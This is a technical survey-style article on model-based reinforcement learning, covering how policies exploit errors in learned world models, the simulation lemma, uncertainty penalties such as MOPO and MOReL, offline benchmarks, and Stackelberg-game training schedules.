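# Adversarially trained world models and game-theoretic model-based reinforcement learning

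## Background: learning a policy inside a learned model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, a function that predicts how the environment will respond to an action, and does much of its practice inside that model. Simulated practice takes few resources and does no physical damage. But every learned model has errors, and a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) can score well in the model by exploiting those errors and then fail in the real environment. Researchers call this model exploitation.

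One broad family of remedies subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model appears uncertain, and the other makes the model an adversary of the policy. Some adversarial methods treat the two as players in a game, such as a Stackelberg game, where a leader moves first and a follower responds. Others train the model to lower the policy's value as far as the recorded data permit, so the policy must do well in the worst model of an uncertainty set, the set of models still plausible given the data. Whether an adversarial model protects better than a penalty depends on how model errors reduce a policy's return.

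### The training loop

Take a simulated two-legged robot that has to learn to walk. At each time step its state consists of its joint angles and velocities, its action is the set of torques its motors apply, and its reward is a number that grows with the distance it moves forward. The policy, π, picks an action in each state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of the rewards it earns, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

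V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount factor γ as an assumption that the episode has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. With γ = 0.99, the robot looks ahead about 100 steps. Theorists call this number, 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. Averaging the value over the robot's starting states gives a single number for the whole policy, J(π).

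The world model is usually a neural network. It takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over next states, often with a predicted reward. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability it gives the recorded transitions, and the result is the maximum-likelihood model.

Learning then runs in a loop. The robot acts and records what happens, and the algorithm fits the model to the record. The algorithm then generates short simulated sequences, called rollouts, by picking states from the record and letting the policy act in the model for a few steps from each. It improves the policy on these rollouts, sometimes mixing in real transitions, and the robot acts again with the improved policy. According to Murphy, the rollouts start from recorded states because the model is likely to be reliable near them, and they are short because errors compound, since each slightly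 wrong predicted posture becomes the input to the next prediction.

The policy improvement step commonly uses an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates value, often as Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action, and then shifts the actor towards actions with a higher Q. The critic makes short rollouts workable because it estimates the rewards that would follow the last simulated step. It also spreads the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a forward lurch ends in a good posture, the critic raises its estimate for the lurch, and then for the steps that lead up to it.

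### Why optimisation finds the errors

Let J(π) be a policy's value in the real environment, Ĵ(π) its value in the model, and e(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π) the amount by which the model overstates it. Suppose training finds π̂, the policy with the highest value in the model, while π\* is the policy that is really best. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π\* in the model,

J(π̂) + e(π̂) ≥ J(π\*) + e(π\*),

and moving terms across gives

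e(π̂) − e(π\*) ≥ J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≥ 0.

The model therefore overstates the value of the chosen policy at least as much as that of the best policy, and the real value lost is at most the difference between these two overstatements. If the model overstated every policy's value by the same amount, no real value would be lost.

Suppose 100 gaits are all really worth 50, and a model estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 10. The highest estimate will be about 75, although that gait is still worth only 50. The model's estimate is unbiased for any gait chosen in advance, but badly biased for the gait chosen because its estimate is highest. Training a neural-network policy searches over far more than 100 candidates, and it does so by following the gradient of Ĵ. That gradient is the gradient of J plus the gradient of e, so training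 pushes the policy toward higher error as well as higher real value.

Online learning corrects this at least partly. The robot tries the gait that the model overrates and falls over, the fall is added to the data, and the next model predicts it. In offline reinforcement learning the dataset is fixed, so the robot can't try the gait and collect the data that would correct the model. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes how a policy optimised in a model simply fitted to such a dataset learns to exploit the regions that the data do not cover.

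Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) ran nearly this experiment in *NeoRL*, a benchmark for offline learning. They fitted a maximum-likelihood model, left it fixed, and trained policies on ten-step rollouts, with and without a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. On one mid-quality dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy that had collected the data earned a return of 5,568 and a random policy earned −298. The penalised policy reached 6,060, but the unpenalised one reached only −9, even though they had chosen the model with the lowest prediction error on held-out data and had tested in the real environment to find the best training settings. They attribute the collapse to model exploitation. They infer this from the low real returns, without comparing them with the values the model predicted, but the explanation fits the pattern across the robot tasks. On one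 stock-trading dataset, however, the unpenalised policy earned 1,213, nearly double the return of the benchmark's expert.

Ideally, one could detect a bad policy from recorded data before using it. Qin and colleagues tried fitted Q evaluation, which trains a critic for a finished policy on the dataset alone. Across nine datasets for a walking robot, its ranking of the candidate policies had on average no correlation with the true ranking. On a scale from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best, the policy it ranked first scored 0.09 on average, while a random pick scored 0.43. This result covers only one evaluation method and one robot, but it suggests that an offline learner may have little basis for telling good policies from bad ones.

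### How much a model error can cost

To bound the damage one needs a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the truth. Two are in common use, and a coin illustrates both. Suppose a coin is fair and a model gives heads a probability of 0.6. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. It is the largest mistake the model can make about the probability of any event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the true probability over the model's:

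0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, whereas total variation never exceeds 1. Both matter because maximum-likelihood training reduces the KL divergence on the recorded data, while the theory of value errors mostly uses total variation. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2), which is 0.101 for this coin.

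The basic result about value errors is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the model knows the reward function, and its next-state distribution is within total variation ε of the truth in every state and for every action. Then for every policy

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γεR_max/(1 − γ)².

A small model error everywhere can change a policy's value by up to that error times the square of the effective horizon. One factor of the horizon arises because a single wrong prediction moves at most ε of the probability between states whose values differ by at most R_max/(1 − γ). The other arises because the mistake can recur at every step. The constants vary between papers. For example, *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has an extra factor of 2.

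The bound is very loose for long horizons. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a model error of 1 per cent, it allows a value error of 99, although no policy can be worth more than 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the looseness to the standard proof, which adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. The paper's corrected bound for the same case is about 50, and an example that attains it shows that no tighter bound exists. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step while upright and in reality has a 1 per cent chance per step of falling permanently, but the model omits the fall. The value is 100 in the model, while the true value is about 50. The paper also shows that a policy optimised in the model can fall short of the best real policy by at most twice the bound, because both overstatements in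 the inequality above can contribute to the gap.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness of this worst-case bound that improvement has to come from the objective used to train the model, such as a minimax one, rather than from sharper analysis. It is fair to conclude that improvement has to come from the objective, but a tight worst-case bound does not show that minimax training helps in practice.

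The more serious difficulty is that the lemma requires a bound on the model's largest error over all states and actions. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such a bound is hard to achieve or even assess, while training controls only the average error on data from the policy that collected it. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that replaces the maximum with an average over the states the evaluated policy visits inside the model. The model therefore needs to be accurate where the new policy goes, but its error is measured on data from where the old policy went. The survey's second version of the lemma adds a term for the divergence between the two policies. The survey also says that some algorithms keep rollouts under about ten steps because the error grows quadratically.

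### Two meanings of robustness

Papers on these methods use the word "robust" for two properties. The first is robustness to errors in the learned model, which means the policy should do well in the real environment that produced the data even though the model is wrong. The second is robustness to noise in the real environment or to changes in it after training, such as a worn knee joint or an icy floor.

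Rigter distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain even with perfect knowledge. The usual robust objective is to maximize expected value in the worst plausible model. According to Rigter, this guards against epistemic uncertainty but is neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty, because only the average outcome within each model counts. It can also be overly cautious, giving up performance in most cases to do better in an unlikely one.

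Such an objective also doesn't cover an environment that changes later. If every recorded step took place on a dry floor, the models that fit the record describe a dry floor and may not include an icy one. Conversely, training against random pushes may teach the robot to keep its balance but still leave it exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics. Because a method can have one kind of robustness without the other, evidence of one is little evidence of the other.

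### The D4RL and NeoRL benchmarks

Most published results for these methods come from two collections of offline datasets. In both, the "real environment" is a hand-built simulator. The robot tasks use the MuJoCo physics engine. The learner trains only on the recorded data, and researchers test the finished policy in the simulator.

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) covers mazes, robot hands, traffic and driving, but the model-based literature relies mainly on three robots: the one-legged Hopper, HalfCheetah, and Walker2d, which resembles the robot described above. Each robot comes with several datasets.

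| D4RL dataset | Source of the data | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | a randomly initialised policy | 1 million |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything recorded while training up to the medium level | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
| medium-expert | expert data and weaker data in equal parts | 2 million |

Scores are normalised so that results on different robots are comparable:

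normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

A random policy thus scores 0, an expert scores 100, and a policy that beats the expert scores above 100. The expert for these robots is an agent that learned online. The return in the formula is undiscounted. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert, so a return of 6,000 corresponds to a score of about 51. Fu and colleagues warn that tuning an algorithm's settings by testing in the simulator makes results look better than an offline user could expect, and they set aside tasks for tuning.

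Qin and colleagues designed NeoRL to be closer to industrial practice, where operators act cautiously and records are short. Their low, medium and high datasets come from policies that achieve about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the expert's return, with 99, 999 or 9,999 recorded trajectories. Such data are narrow, and the offline algorithms they tested failed to beat simple imitation of the recorded actions in 153 of 306 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Later papers tend to use only part of the benchmark. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), for instance, uses the three MuJoCo robots with 1,000 trajectories each and applies the D4RL normalisation.

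Results on these robots mainly concern the first meaning of robustness. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that D4RL does not explore random environments in depth. NeoRL includes noisy environments, including an industrial control task and a building-energy task, but a paper that uses only the MuJoCo robots omits them. A successor, NeoRL2, comes closer to testing the second meaning. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes its tasks as modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with time delays, external disturbances and limited data.

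## Reward penalties for model uncertainty: MOPO, MOReL and their successors

A reward penalty depends on the model's estimated error at each simulated step, so a policy loses simulated reward only for the steps it takes where the model is uncertain. The simulation lemma's bound, by contrast, depends on the model's largest error anywhere. Two groups developed this kind of penalty concurrently in 2020. MOPO uses a graded penalty, and MOReL uses a cut-off.

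### MOPO: subtracting the estimated error

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact expression for how much a model overstates a policy's value. Let V be the policy's real value function, and for each state and action define

G(s, a) = E[V(s′)] under the model − E[V(s′)] in the real environment.

Suppose the model predicts that a lurch always leaves the walking robot in an upright posture worth 80, while in reality it falls one time in ten and earns nothing afterwards. Then G is 80 − 72 = 8. The total overstatement is

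Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γE[ G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the states and actions come from rollouts in the model. The proof considers rollouts that spend their first j steps in the model and then continue in the real environment. Raising j by one replaces a single real transition with a simulated one, which changes the expected return by γ^(j+1) times the average G at that step. Adding up these changes gives the formula.

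An offline learner can't compute G, because it depends on the real environment. But if all values lie between 0 and V_max, G is at most V_max times the total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth. Suppose a function u(s, a) is at least as large as this distance for every state and action. Yu and colleagues call such a function an admissible error estimator. They train the policy in the model with the reward

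r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − βu(s, a), where β = γV_max.

The resulting penalised value, J̃(π), never exceeds the real value J(π). (Yu and colleagues write the penalty weight β as λ. They also allow negative rewards, which double the range of values, so the weight should then double too. Their appendix misses this because it equates two definitions of total variation that differ by a factor of 2.)

The guarantee for the learned policy follows in one line. Let π̃ be the policy with the highest penalised value, and let U(π) be the discounted sum of u along the rollouts of π in the model. Then for every policy π,

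J(π̃) ≥ J̃(π̃) ≥ J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − βU(π) ≥ J(π) − 2βU(π).

If π is the policy that collected the data, U(π) should be small, so π̃ should perform almost as well as π or better. If π is the best policy, how much worse π̃ can be depends only on the estimated errors at the states and actions π visits in the model.

All of this depends on the assumption about u, which Murphy describes as access to an error oracle. MOPO's practical algorithm has no such oracle, so it trains an ensemble of seven neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward. It then sets u to the largest predicted standard deviation in the ensemble. The penalty itself has a sound justification, but this estimate of the error is a heuristic. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee, and they choose β by tuning.

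### MOReL: stopping where the models disagree

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off to separate known state-action pairs from unknown ones. A pair is known if the model's prediction there is guaranteed to be within total variation distance α of the truth, and unknown otherwise, even if the prediction happens to be right. They then alter the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state, HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

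Suppose rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, κ equals R_max, and the model has the right distribution of starting states. Then the value J_H(π) in the altered model satisfies

J_H(π) ≤ J(π) + 2γαR_max/(1 − γ)²

J_H(π) ≥ J(π) − 2γαR_max/(1 − γ)² − 2R_max E[γ^T]/(1 − γ),

where T is the time at which the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. The upper bound limits exploitation. It resembles the simulation lemma, but α covers only the known pairs. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, an α of just 0.001 still allows an overstatement of about 20. The last term of the lower bound is the cost of caution. A policy that reaches an unknown pair after 100 steps may lose up to 73 points of value in the altered model, but one that gets there after 500 steps loses little more than 1.

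Kidambi and colleagues also construct an environment where the data leave out some of what the best policy does, and show that no offline algorithm can improve on their guarantee there by more than a logarithmic factor. This result applies to the ideal detector of unknown state-action pairs. The practical version trains four networks, finds the largest distance between any two of their next-state predictions, and treats a pair as unknown when that distance exceeds a hand-set threshold.

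The practical version behaved roughly as the theory predicts. On data from partly trained policies for four simulated robots, the policy's value in the altered model never substantially exceeded its real return during training. Without the HALT state, the policies initially did about as well as those of earlier offline algorithms, but on three of the robots their real returns could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. These results are more direct evidence that the policy was not exploiting the model than a good final score would be, although they come from only one kind of dataset.

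Yu and colleagues argue that a graded penalty has an advantage over a cut-off because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), however, describes MOPO and MOReL as working similarly, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOPO's penalty and MOReL's altered model as components that one algorithm can combine. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a cut-off. It ends rollouts in uncertain regions and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a HALT state whose reward is zero.

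### The penalty as a worst case

A penalty of the same form as MOPO's also follows from imagining an adversary. Suppose the adversary may change the model's prediction for each state and action by up to ε(s, a) in total variation, and that the real environment lies within these limits. The most harmful change takes a probability of ε away from the most valuable next states and gives it to the least valuable. If values lie between 0 and V_max, the expected next value falls by at most εV_max. Let V_w be the policy's value against this adversary. Then, averaged over the policy's actions,

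V_w(s) ≥ E[ r(s, a) − γε(s, a)V_max + γV_w(s′) ],

where s′ comes from the unaltered model. Applying the same inequality to V_w(s′), and then to every later state, turns the right-hand side into the value of the policy with a penalty of γεV_max per step. The penalised value is therefore no higher than the worst-case value, which is no higher than the real value.

With γ = 0.99, V_max = 100 and ε = 0.05, the penalty is 0.99 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.95 per step, while the maximum reward is 1. A policy that earned the full reward but had this model error at every step would have a penalised value of (1 − 4.95)/0.01 = −395. Its real value can't be below 0, so the bound is correct but useless. An error of about 1 per cent at every step is enough to cancel the full reward.

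The penalty is so large because it is based on a loss of the full 100 for every unit of shifted probability. In the earlier example, the robot receives a reward of 1 per step while upright, and the model omits falls. The worst an adversary with ε = 0.05 can do is make the robot fall permanently with a probability of 5 per cent per step, which reduces the robot's value to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 16.8. A penalty of only 0.83 per step gives the same value, because an upright robot is worth 16.8 in the worst model and a fall therefore loses 16.8 rather than 100.

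An explicit adversary can thus give a much tighter lower bound than the fixed penalty under the same assumptions about the model's error. But if ε is too small somewhere, the real environment may lie outside the adversary's limits, and then neither the worst-case value nor the penalised value is a guaranteed lower bound. Adversarial methods still have to set these limits, though they may do so differently. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, for example, sets them on the average error over the whole dataset.

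MOReL's cut-off fits the same description. In its altered model, the adversary has no control over transitions from known state-action pairs and full control (ε = 1) over transitions from unknown ones, where it sends the agent to the worst state.

### Penalty sizes in practice

On the D4RL robots, Yu and colleagues used penalty weights between 0.5 and 5, much smaller than the formula β = γV_max gives. The formula gives 99 when γ = 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, and at least 1,200 for HalfCheetah, because an expert earns about 12 per step over a 1,000-step episode. The comparison is only suggestive, since MOPO multiplies its weight by a standard deviation in the units of the predicted state and reward, while the formula is for a total variation distance between 0 and 1.

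Total variation is useless on these robots. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so the true next state is a single point, and a normal distribution gives any single point a probability of zero. The total variation distance between MOPO's prediction and the truth is therefore always 1, however accurate the prediction. An admissible u would have to be at least 1 everywhere, which gives the policy no information about where the model is reliable.

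Yu and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids this problem, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic predictions, it is the distance between the predicted states. The penalty weight then depends on how steeply the real value can change between nearby states, and they concede that an assumption about this is generally impossible to verify. The value could change steeply for a robot about to fall, since a small difference in posture may decide whether it recovers.

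In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tuned the penalty separately on 12 D4RL datasets and found that the best weights ranged from 0.21 to 39.08. With the same robot and uncertainty estimate, the best weight was 4.46 on Hopper's random dataset and 37.28 on its medium dataset. In theory, the weight depends only on the discount factor and the range of rewards, so it should not change with the data. The tuned weight seems to compensate for an uncertainty estimate whose scale is wrong by a different factor on each dataset.

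Tuning the penalty weight for each environment is awkward in offline use, and Lu and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic. They also tested a rule that adjusts the weight automatically during training. With the same settings on every dataset, it scored 43 per cent higher on average than MOPO.

### How well the estimates track real errors

Lu and colleagues also tested the uncertainty estimates directly, on HalfCheetah and Hopper. In the first test, they trained models on one dataset and compared the estimates with the models' actual errors on other datasets for the same robot. In a harder test, they trained policies without any penalty, selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their simulated steps in MuJoCo to find the true next states. The table gives rank correlations between estimated and actual error, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means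 no relation.

| Uncertainty estimate | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
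| Variance of the log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The uncertainty estimates in MOPO and MOReL clearly help predict the model's error. The simple standard deviation of the ensemble, which combines the networks' predicted noise with their disagreement, predicts it slightly better than either. All three estimates become noticeably less reliable on HalfCheetah, but not on Hopper, when a policy is exploiting the model, which is when the penalty matters most.

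A rank correlation can't show that an estimate is an upper bound on the model's error, as MOPO's theorem requires. An estimate could rank every error perfectly and still be ten times too small. A larger penalty weight would correct a uniform shortfall, but not a few places where the estimate is near zero and the error is large, which an optimiser will tend to find. The harder test may even make the estimates look better in this respect than they are, because its policies were trained without a penalty, so training didn't steer them towards steps where the estimate was too low.

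Lu and colleagues found that errors along a rollout come in spikes rather than growing steadily, and that the simulation can return to realistic states after a spike. They therefore tested how well the uncertainty estimates in MOPO and MOReL detect spikes, defined as the largest 1 per cent of errors. Both estimates were higher for a spike than for an ordinary step 92 to 93 per cent of the time. Their average precision, roughly the share of flagged steps that are real spikes, was only 0.20 to 0.26. This is far better than the 0.01 or so expected from flagging steps at random, but a threshold low enough to catch most spikes would also penalise many harmless steps.

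The uncertainty estimates were better at detecting the model's errors than at detecting distance from the dataset. Lu and colleagues think this may be an advantage, because a policy can benefit from visiting unfamiliar states if the model predicts them accurately.

Yu and colleagues replaced MOPO's estimate of the model's error with the true prediction error, which they could calculate in the simulator. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, the return rose from 6,406 to 6,984. When the same robot had to learn to jump from data collected while learning to run, the return fell slightly, from 4,017 to 3,819. They conclude that the estimate works well. The medium-replay result is weak support, because removing the penalty gave almost the same return as MOPO's estimate, 6,409. The jumping task is a better test, because the average return there without a penalty was −981, with enormous variation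 between runs. MOPO's estimate was evidently good enough to prevent that failure, although it comes with no guarantee.

More recent papers tend to be more critical of uncertainty estimates. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* says that estimates from neural networks may be unreliable, but it cites earlier work for this claim, including a paper by Lu and colleagues. Their results are more mixed than the claim suggests.

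### MOBILE, Count-MORL and VIPO

Later penalty methods mostly changed how uncertainty is estimated. Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MOBILE, which measures disagreement about value, whereas MOReL measures disagreement about the next state. For each network in the ensemble, MOBILE computes a training target for the critic from the next state that network predicts. It uses the spread of these targets as the uncertainty estimate and lowers the critic's target more when the spread is larger.

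If two networks place the robot's foot in different positions but the critic values both at 60, MOBILE applies almost no penalty. The penalty is large if the networks differ by a few degrees in the tilt of the torso and the critic values one posture at 60 and the other at 5. MOBILE's penalty is therefore closer to the quantity G in MOPO's derivation, which is a difference in value. Sun and colleagues describe measures based on the predicted next state, such as MOPO's, as loose bounds on the error that matters, and report that their own estimate is significantly closer to that error. However, MOBILE's critic is learned, and if it wrongly assigns the same high value to every unfamiliar posture, the targets agree and the penalty disappears.

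Kim and Oh (2023), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-Based Conservatism*, estimate model uncertainty from how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. They justify this by proving that the model's estimation error shrinks as this frequency rises, and they also prove that the policy learned by their algorithm, Count-MORL, is near-optimal. Continuous states, such as a robot's joint angles, almost never repeat exactly, so the algorithm converts states and actions into short hash codes and counts the codes. The usefulness of the counts therefore depends on how the codes group states and actions. A code that covers both stable and unstable postures can have a high count even if the data contain few unstable ones. Counting also loses the advantage that Lu and colleagues saw in ensembles, since a rare pair can still be easy to predict.

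*VIPO* (2025) argues that heuristic uncertainty estimates are unreliable and therefore changes how the model learns. The model learns both to fit the recorded transitions and to reduce the inconsistency between values estimated from the data and values estimated through the model. Adversarial training also uses the value function to shape the model's predictions, but its aim is to lower the policy's value rather than to make the model more accurate.

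## Model and policy as players in a Stackelberg game

A reward penalty relies on an estimate of where the model is wrong. An agent that can still act in the real environment has another option, which is to try the policy and see. In *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar describe this online process as a game. Write Ĵ(π, m) for the value of policy π in model m. Let ℓ(m, π) be the KL divergence between the true next-state distribution and m's prediction, averaged over the states and actions that π visits in the real environment. The game has two players:

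- The policy player chooses π to maximize Ĵ(π, m).
- The model player chooses m to minimize ℓ(m, π).

The model's objective in this game contains no rewards, so the model is not trained to lower the policy's value, as an adversarial model would be. The model's and policy's objectives still depend on each other, because the policy trains inside the model and the model trains on data from the policy.

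New data correct the model errors that the policy exploits, as in online learning generally. Once the robot has tried a lurch that the model overrates and fallen, the fall counts in the model player's loss. Offline, nobody can compute ℓ for a new policy, because ℓ is an average over the real states that the policy would visit, and the policy has not yet been run.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

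A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. The paper's main theorem concerns approximate equilibria. Suppose that, under policy π, the model's average KL error is at most ε_M at every time step, and that no policy scores more than ε_π above π in the model. Then the best real policy π\* beats π by at most

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ ε_π + 2γ√ε_M R_max/(1 − γ)² + 2R_max D/(1 − γ).

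Here D is the total variation distance between the states and actions that π\* visits in the real environment and those it visits in the model, with later steps discounted.

The proof adds and subtracts the two policies' values in the model:

J(π\*) − J(π) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the model underestimates the best policy's return, and D bounds it. The middle bracket is at most ε_π, the shortfall in policy optimisation. The last bracket is the amount by which the model overestimates π's return. Pinsker's inequality converts the KL error into a total variation error of at most √ε_M per step, so after t steps the simulated and real state distributions differ by at most t√ε_M. Discounting and summing these differences gives the model-error term, which contains the square of the effective horizon.

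A policy π exploits the model only when the model overstates π's return, and the theorem bounds this overstatement in terms of the model's error on the states π visits in the real environment. An online learner can estimate that error by running π. MOPO's guarantee instead requires an upper bound on the model's error for every state and action. In this respect, the game-theoretic approach is better justified if the agent can keep collecting data.

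The theorem identifies what can go wrong, but its bound is far too loose to certify a policy. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a KL error of 0.0001, the model-error term is 2γ√0.0001/(1 − γ)² = 198, almost twice the largest possible return of 100. For two normal distributions with the same spread, that KL error means the predicted mean is off by only about 1.4 per cent of a standard deviation. Using Pinsker's inequality at full strength and assuming that rewards are never negative reduces the term only to 70. To bring the term as stated below 1, the KL error would have to fall below about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹. On a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo, the KL divergence is infinite unless the model predicts the next state exactly.

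The mismatch term, which contains D, allows a different failure, in which the model understates the value of a policy that the robot never tries, without overstating any. Suppose standing still earns the robot 0.1 per step and walking earns 1, so that standing is worth 10 and walking 100. If the model wrongly predicts that any step forward ends in a fall, standing still is the best policy in the model, and the model's predictions about standing still are perfectly accurate. Neither player can improve by changing, and both ε_π and ε_M are zero, but the robot earns 90 less than it would by walking.

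Rajeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that the game can have several equilibria and attribute the mismatch term to the exploration problem, which also affects model-free methods. They suggest starting episodes from a wide range of states so that the model learns about more of the environment. Their claim that the policy is near-optimal at equilibrium therefore holds only if the model also simulates the best policy well.

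### Leaders, followers and the implicit gradient

Even when an equilibrium exists, players who adjust at the same time may not reach it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which one player controls x and tries to raise the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to lower it. They start at x = y = 0.5 and take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1. They spiral away from the equilibrium at x = y = 0, and after fifty steps their distance from it has grown from 0.707 to 0.907.

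In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice, and the follower observes it and responds as well as it can. The leader takes that response into account when choosing. Another of Garrido-Merchán's examples shows how much the leader can gain by committing first. Each cell of the table gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
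| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at once, top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower plays left and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to choosing between top and bottom by a fair coin toss, the follower expects ½ from either reply. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour and plays right, the leader averages 3.5. A more cautious convention assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader. This convention matters for models because many models can fit the same data equally well.

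With neural networks the players choose parameters, and the leader needs a gradient. Let the leader's parameters be a and the follower's b, with losses L₁(a, b) and L₂(a, b), and let b\*(a) be the follower's best response. The leader's full gradient is

dL₁/da = ∂L₁/∂a + (db\*/da)ᵀ ∂L₁/∂b.

The last part is the implicit term. It accounts for the way the follower's response shifts when the leader moves. One can calculate the shift without retraining the follower. At the best response ∂L₂/∂b is zero, and it has to stay zero as a changes, so differentiating it gives

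db\*/da = −(∂²L₂/∂b²)⁻¹ ∂²L₂/∂b∂a.

Suppose the leader chooses a to minimize L₁ = (a − 1)² + b, and the follower chooses b to minimize L₂ = (b − 2a)², so the follower always picks b = 2a. A leader that ignores the implicit term follows the gradient 2(a − 1) and converges to a = 1, where its loss is 2. The full gradient is 2(a − 1) + 2, which leads to a = 0 and a loss of 1.

Anticipation can also make learning more stable. In the spiral example, Garrido-Merchán has the player who controls x anticipate one gradient step by the other player. The distance from equilibrium then shrinks from 0.707 to 0.502 over the same fifty steps.

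### Four ways to update the players

Rajeswaran and colleagues compare four schedules for training the policy and the model.

With simultaneous gradient steps, the policy takes one step to improve its value in the current model while the model takes one step to reduce its error on the current policy's data. Each step holds the other player fixed. The small changes make the method cautious, but it wastes data because an improved model could support many policy steps before the robot needs to act again.

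With mutual best response, the algorithm optimises the policy fully in the old model and at the same time refits the model fully to data from the old policy. The new policy may then visit states that are missing from the new model's training data.

The two Stackelberg algorithms let one player move fast and the other slowly. Policy as leader, or PAL, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
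2. Refit the model closely to recent data, so that it is accurate for this policy.
3. Improve the policy by a few small steps in the new model.

Model as leader, or MAL, reverses the speeds:

1. Optimise the policy at length in the current model.
2. Run the optimised policy and add the results to all earlier data.
3. Train the model briefly on the whole collection, so that it changes only gradually.

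The practical settings show how different the two are.

| Setting | PAL | MAL |
|---|---|---|
| Policy updates per round | 4 | 25 |
| New real samples per round, at most | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Data for fitting the model | latest 2,500 samples | all samples so far |
| Passes through the data per round | 100 | 10 |

PAL resembles older trust-region methods, which keep each new policy close to the last one so that the model remains valid. MAL resembles methods that don't limit how much the policy changes and correct the model with accumulated data. Rajeswaran and colleagues present these apparently opposed traditions as two ways of solving the same game.

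MAL gives the policy ample opportunity to exploit errors in the current model in every round, and relies on the next real trial to expose them. A bad trial does little harm in a simulator but can damage a physical robot. Under PAL, the policy has less opportunity to move away from the data before the model is refitted.

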